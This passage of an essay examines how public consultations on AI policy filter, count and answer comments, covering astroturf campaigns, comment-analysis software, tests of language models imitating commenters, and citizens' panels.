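When a group isn't invited to a consultation, the other guests probably won't raise its concerns. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) covers 42.3 million comments on US federal rules from 2016 to 2026 and uses language models to classify the concern behind each claim. About 63% of industry's claims were about costs and jobs, and 67% of law firms' claims were about legal authority. Safety accounted for 39% of labour unions' claims but only 2% of industry's. These are averages over all kinds of rules, not only AI,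 but the groups also differed when they commented on the same rule. If an organiser doesn't invite unions, the discussion may include very little about safety at work, however many other people attend.

Forms can exclude people too. All three governments relied heavily on websites, which is a barrier for anyone without internet access. Colombia's form asked about sex, ethnicity and disability. Some people may have disliked these questions, but the answers would let the ministry see which groups were missing. Australia and the US could tell only that a submission came from an individual.

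### Sorting 13,698 comments

Once comments arrive, someone has to decide which ones to read closely. Tran and colleagues did this for their study of evidence in federal AI dockets and reported the numbers at each stage.

| Stage | Comments left |
|---|---|
| Collected from 40 dockets | 13,698 |
| After removing comments shorter than two pages | 3,246 |
| After removing duplicates, extra attachments and files without readable text | 2,664 |

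The two-page rule removed 10,452 comments, or 76% of the total. Individuals wrote 8,327 of them. The researchers had no information about who wrote the other 2,125, most of which were about a paragraph long.

The researchers wanted to know what evidence commenters cite, so it was reasonable to leave out short comments and duplicate form letters. One-paragraph comments rarely cite anything, and earlier research had found that very short comments seldom have much substance. If the researchers had kept every copy of a form letter, they could have counted one campaign's sources thousands of times.

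An agency that sorted comments the same way would get a different picture of who had written. Individuals sent at least 61% of the comments that Tran and colleagues collected, but after sorting, businesses were the largest group. Officials would still see the arguments that organisations made on behalf of other people. They would lose most first-hand accounts, including the woman's, because a complaint like "nobody could tell me who was responsible" doesn't fill two pages. They would also have no idea how many people had reported the same problem.

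Removing duplicates can have a similar effect. Tran and colleagues compared every pair of comments in a docket and treated two as near-duplicates if their similarity score was above 0.90. The score is 1 for identical texts and falls with the number of characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn one into the other, relative to their combined length. Suppose a campaign provides a 1,000-character letter and the woman adds a sentence: "The clinic's assistant told my ex-husband when my next appointment was." With the space before it, her sentence adds 72 characters out of a combined 2,072, so the score is about 0.97. The software would class her letter as a near-duplicate, although her sentence is the only new information in it.

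The researchers' example of a near-duplicate pair came from an artist in the animation industry and the owner of a small business that serves entertainment clients. Both used the same letter opposing AI companies' requests for copyright exceptions, changing the details about their work. A study of citations loses nothing by dropping these letters, but an official who wanted to know which trades were affected would need to read the changed words.

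### Campaigns, false names and AI-written letters

Officials have good reasons to want filters. Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, found that the number of comments published on regulations.gov rulemaking dockets rose from an average of about 46,000 a year in 2000 to 2007 to 1.52 million a year in 2016 to 2025. A few dockets attract most of the comments, and very large responses are becoming more common.

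Large comment totals can come from several practices that call for different treatment. In a mass comment campaign, an organisation writes a letter and asks its supporters to send it. The supporters are real and usually agree with the letter. Someone may also send a letter in the name of a person who never approved it. AI can help a real person write her own letter, but it can also produce large numbers of letters from people who don't exist.

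The largest known case of false identities predates current AI. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received nearly 23 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules. New York's attorney general later identified at least 18 million as inauthentic, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Discussing Applications of Generative AI to Rule Development and Evaluation*.

In the best-documented recent case, the board that regulates air quality for 17 million people in Southern California voted 7 to 5 in June 2025 against rules to phase down gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Takemura reported in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that a public affairs consultant had hired a company called CiviClick to produce them. The consultant, whose firm's clients include the parent company of the local gas utility, said publicly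 that the emails had made a massive difference.

Staff became suspicious when one email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. The magazine Planning reported that they also examined language patterns and metadata. They then contacted 172 people whose names were on the comments. Five replied. Two confirmed that they had sent a letter, and three knew nothing about it. Those five may not be representative, because people whose names had been misused may have been more likely to reply out of anger, or less likely because they took the message for spam. The agency said it could not draw a conclusion about the whole batch.

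Whether CiviClick used AI is also disputed. It advertises an AI-powered platform, but its chief executive denied using AI in this campaign. According to Government Technology, he had said the company contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates. If so, 20,000 genuine replies would be a response rate of about 4%, which is plausible. In March 2026, state legislators asked California's attorney general to investigate (CleanTechnica, *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign*, 2026).

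Takemura describes two similar cases. In North Carolina, county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline, sent in a campaign that involved CiviClick, and found that the supposed senders had not written them. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people denied sending comments submitted in their names against air-quality rules. The same methods could be used on an AI docket.

The comment count on regulations.gov could rise without anyone writing more comments. Until the government removed the question on 4 September 2026, the site's comment form asked people who attached a file how many others it represented, and added their answer to the displayed total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, tested this on one docket, and its count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Press reports, including Roll Call's *Critics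 mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026), had put the number of responses to a proposed change in federal grant rules at around 500,000, when the true figure was about 164,000.

Officials can easily remove identical letters, but a campaign can, with little effort, have a language model rewrite its letter for each signatory so that no two versions score above 0.90. A filter would then keep a thousand invented letters and drop the woman's, because she had used a template without disguising it. The Southern California agency is considering a system to verify that commenters are human. This would catch some fakes but might also deter people with a reason to stay anonymous, such as an employee describing her company's software. Of the individuals whose submissions Aaronson and Moreno counted, 29% in Australia and 34% in the US gave no name.

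The US advisory body ACUS adopted recommendations on mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments in 2021. The White House's *Modernizing the Regulatory Comment Process* (2024) announced steps to address the same problems. In October 2026 ACUS asked the public how agencies should process comments.

### Software that reads comments

At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse comments, according to Spangher and colleagues. The tools can group duplicates, sort comments by theme, label each one as for or against, and summarise a batch. Erickson (2026), in a presentation to a scientific committee on the Chesapeake Bay, described interviews with people who read comments for a living. One said, "I don't use AI to read the letters", and instead used it as an index to find passages worth reading.

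Rare views are more likely to reach officials when software helps them search the comments than when it only summarizes them. An official who searches an index for "appointment" can find and open the woman's letter. A one-page summary of the common themes in 50,000 comments will usually leave out her one sentence about an ex-husband, so an official who reads only the summary won't see it.

Spangher and colleagues note that nobody has systematically evaluated such tools, but their own pipeline gives some idea of the errors. About 29% of the comments they collected were unusable because files were unavailable or the software couldn't read them. For NIST, the federal standards institute, only 43% were usable. A model they trained to match comments with the parts of a rule and the official replies scored 0.69 on average, on a scale where 1 means no missed or false matches. It scored below 0.1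 for six agencies, for which they had very few test examples. They therefore passed its likely matches to a larger model for a final decision. When people checked samples of the labels from every stage, 95% were right.

An agency can repeat this kind of check by reading a random sample of comments by hand and comparing the results with the software's output. The sample should include some comments the software marked as irrelevant, because officials who read only the comments it selected won't find the ones it missed.

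Someone has to be responsible for the effects of software that analyses citizens' comments. Guridi, Cheyre and Yang (2024), in *Thoughtful Adoption of NLP for Civic Participation*, interviewed seven politicians and 13 civil servants in Chile and Uruguay about such software. The politicians wanted tools that would show the public that the process was fair and modern, while the civil servants wanted help with their workload. Neither group could say clearly who should deal with unintended consequences. In the US, Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reported growing concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

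### Publication and reply

A comment that officials have read may still not reach the public. Australia left about 12% of its submissions unpublished. US officials removed sensitive medical information from responses to the AI Action Plan before publishing them. This would have protected the woman's privacy, but it might also have deleted the fact she wanted to report.

The three governments varied in how they replied. On 21 March 2024, six days before the US deadline, Davidson said that his agency had "listened to concerns" but did not say what they were. Aaronson and Moreno found that the agency's July report mentioned the request for comments but did not show how the comments had influenced the report. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after its consultation closed. It said that citizens' comments had improved the text, but the researchers found no marked changes to the draft's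 structure or content.

Australia's response took five months and was much better. It linked public concerns to specific measures, including a temporary expert group that worked on AI safeguards until September 2024. It also responded to suggestions from named companies and from one anonymous individual. Aaronson and Moreno still decline to call any of the three governments responsive, arguing that none really changed its policy because of the comments. That seems a little harsh on Australia, since submissions had asked for expert oversight and the government created some.

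Agencies reply more often when the law requires it. In their collection of proposed and final US rules, Spangher and colleagues could link about 18% of all comments to an official response. With near-identical letters counted as one, the share ranged from 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. In those responses, agencies agreed with 25% of the comments, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. For most of the rest, they only acknowledged the comment or left their position unclear. Disagreement is useful to a commenter because she can see the reason and challenge it, but after a request for information (RFI) she may get no reason.

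### Whether AI can stand in for absent commenters

If unions or patients don't comment, an agency could ask a language model what they would have said. Spangher and colleagues tested how well this works on 558 dockets for which they had the real comments. They gave five models from OpenAI and Meta a proposed rule, asked how it should change, and compared the answers with those comments.

Between 18% and 30% of the points the models made matched a point from a real comment. The models were much better at sounding like commenters, with 65% to 82% of their ways of arguing and elements of style also appearing in the real comments. The table compares the claims of one model, GPT-5-mini, with those of human commenters.

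| Share of claims that | GPT-5-mini | Human commenters |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest modifying the proposal | 86% | 44% |
| Oppose it outright | 5% | 30% |
| Make a procedural argument | 60% | 16% |
| Make an argument about values | 4.5% | 27% |
| Draw on experience | 0.8% | 5.8% |

When a model and a real commenter addressed the same point, the researchers also checked whether they took the same side. GPT-5-mini sided with government commenters 65% of the time and with labour unions 48% of the time. Of the five models, all but the smallest agreed least with unions. Other human commenters often disagreed with unions too, but less than the models did.

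Asking GPT-5 to write in seven roles, such as a union or a campaign group, raised its coverage of the points people had made from 38% to 60%, mostly because it wrote far more. The share of its own points that matched one a person had raised rose only from 18% to 20%. Giving it facts from other dockets raised that share to about 25%, so it seems to have lacked information more than instructions. Spangher and colleagues warn that a tool that reduces 100,000 comments to procedural points would give an agency "what the median lawyer would have said".

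The newest model tested was GPT-5, and more recent ones would probably score higher. A low match doesn't make a model's suggestions bad, because they may identify a drafting error that every human missed. Another AI model judged the matches, though its judgments agreed with people's on 87% of a small sample. Better models won't remove the main problem, which is that a model can suggest that a scheduling assistant might leak appointments but can't confirm that one did unless somebody has reported it.

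AI could be more useful to the woman herself. She could tell a chatbot what happened and have it write a two-page letter citing the proposed rule. That letter would pass Tran and colleagues' length test, while her three sentences would not, even though both contain the same facts. As more people do this, length will become a worse guide to which comments deserve attention.

### Reasons and numbers

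Many officials would say they lose nothing important by filtering out short or repeated comments, because a consultation gathers reasons and is not a poll. The National Academy of Public Administration says of US rules, "The process for rulemaking is not democratic." Marcum and Paine, who used to answer public comments as federal officials, point out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments.

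The objection is mostly right about identical letters. If 20,000 people send the same argument, an official needs to consider it only once. Commenters are not a random sample, and anyone with money can pay for more letters, so an agency that counted letters would reward whoever ran the best campaign. Tran and colleagues cite research that found mass comments have little measurable influence on final rules, so agencies already seem to give little weight to the number of letters.

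It is much weaker as a defence of discarding short comments, because a short comment can still give a reason. The number of comments can also be evidence. If 300 patients separately describe leaks from appointment software, an official learns that the problem is common, which one letter couldn't show. But the official needs to know whether the comments describe 300 experiences or are 300 copies of one letter, and can't find out if a filter deletes both.

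Some decisions also depend on what people value, such as whether artists should be able to refuse to let their work be used for training. More data would help answer parts of that question but wouldn't settle it. The legal scholar Nina Mendelson, whom Spangher and colleagues cite, argues that agencies should take individual comments seriously as expressions of democratic preference, though she accepts that their variety makes them hard to use.

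A trade association can speak for thousands of companies in one letter, and officials read it closely. Illustrators who each send a copy of a shared letter are doing something similar. An agency can treat the two alike by reading the shared letter once, noting how many people sent it, and reading what they added. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes a similar approach, in which software counts form letters as a sign of how much the public cares but not as independent technical evidence. The reliability of the count would depend on how well the agency checks who sent the letters.

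### Panels and assemblies

Other remedies try to reach people who would never have written. In 2019 Britain's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research centre, used citizens' juries, in which paid members of the public hear from experts and discuss a question for several days. The two juries, with 36 members in total, considered when people should get an explanation of a decision made by AI. They thought explanations mattered more in hiring and criminal justice than in medical diagnosis, where they cared most about accuracy. The regulator drew on this conclusion in its guidance for companies, where the jurors can find it.

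Belgium held a citizens' panel on AI during its presidency of the Council of the EU in early 2024, bringing together 60 randomly chosen people for three weekends. This removed the first few obstacles, because random selection meant nobody had to find the consultation and the weekends gave everyone time to learn. But EU negotiators had already agreed the text of the AI Act in December 2023, so the panel could influence only later decisions.

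Small groups also miss rare experiences. If software like Calder's has harmed one person in a hundred, a random panel of 60 has about a 55% chance of including nobody who was harmed. A random survey of 1,000 people, like the one Anthropic used for its public constitution, would almost certainly include several, but they would have minutes to answer instead of the days a panel has. Anyone who wants to learn about a particular harm would do better to recruit people who have suffered it, through patients' groups or legal aid offices, and pay them for their time.

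Aaronson and Moreno recommend cheaper steps, including regular online town halls, background material in plain language, and publicity through celebrities and other people the public trusts. Australia held a town hall, but without details of who attended, nobody can tell whether it reached people who would not have sent a submission.

Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI*, tried to get more detailed proposals from a survey. They asked people with no professional link to AI to read short stories about AI causing harm in the news media, such as misinformation or job losses, and suggest who should do what to prevent it. The researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable ideas, which left 228 proposals. A second group rated how much they agreed with each proposal and how high a priority it should be. A language model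 then turned the highest-rated proposals into one-page summaries for policymakers.

The method lets people propose actions as well as choose between them, but views dropped out here too. Before the survey, an expert on the team replaced three of the ten highest-ranked harms, including changes to people's jobs, with others that seemed more open to a policy response. Participants sometimes named the company or branch of government they wanted to act. To make the proposals comparable, the researchers grouped these actors into broad categories, so a demand that Meta do something became a demand on technology companies.
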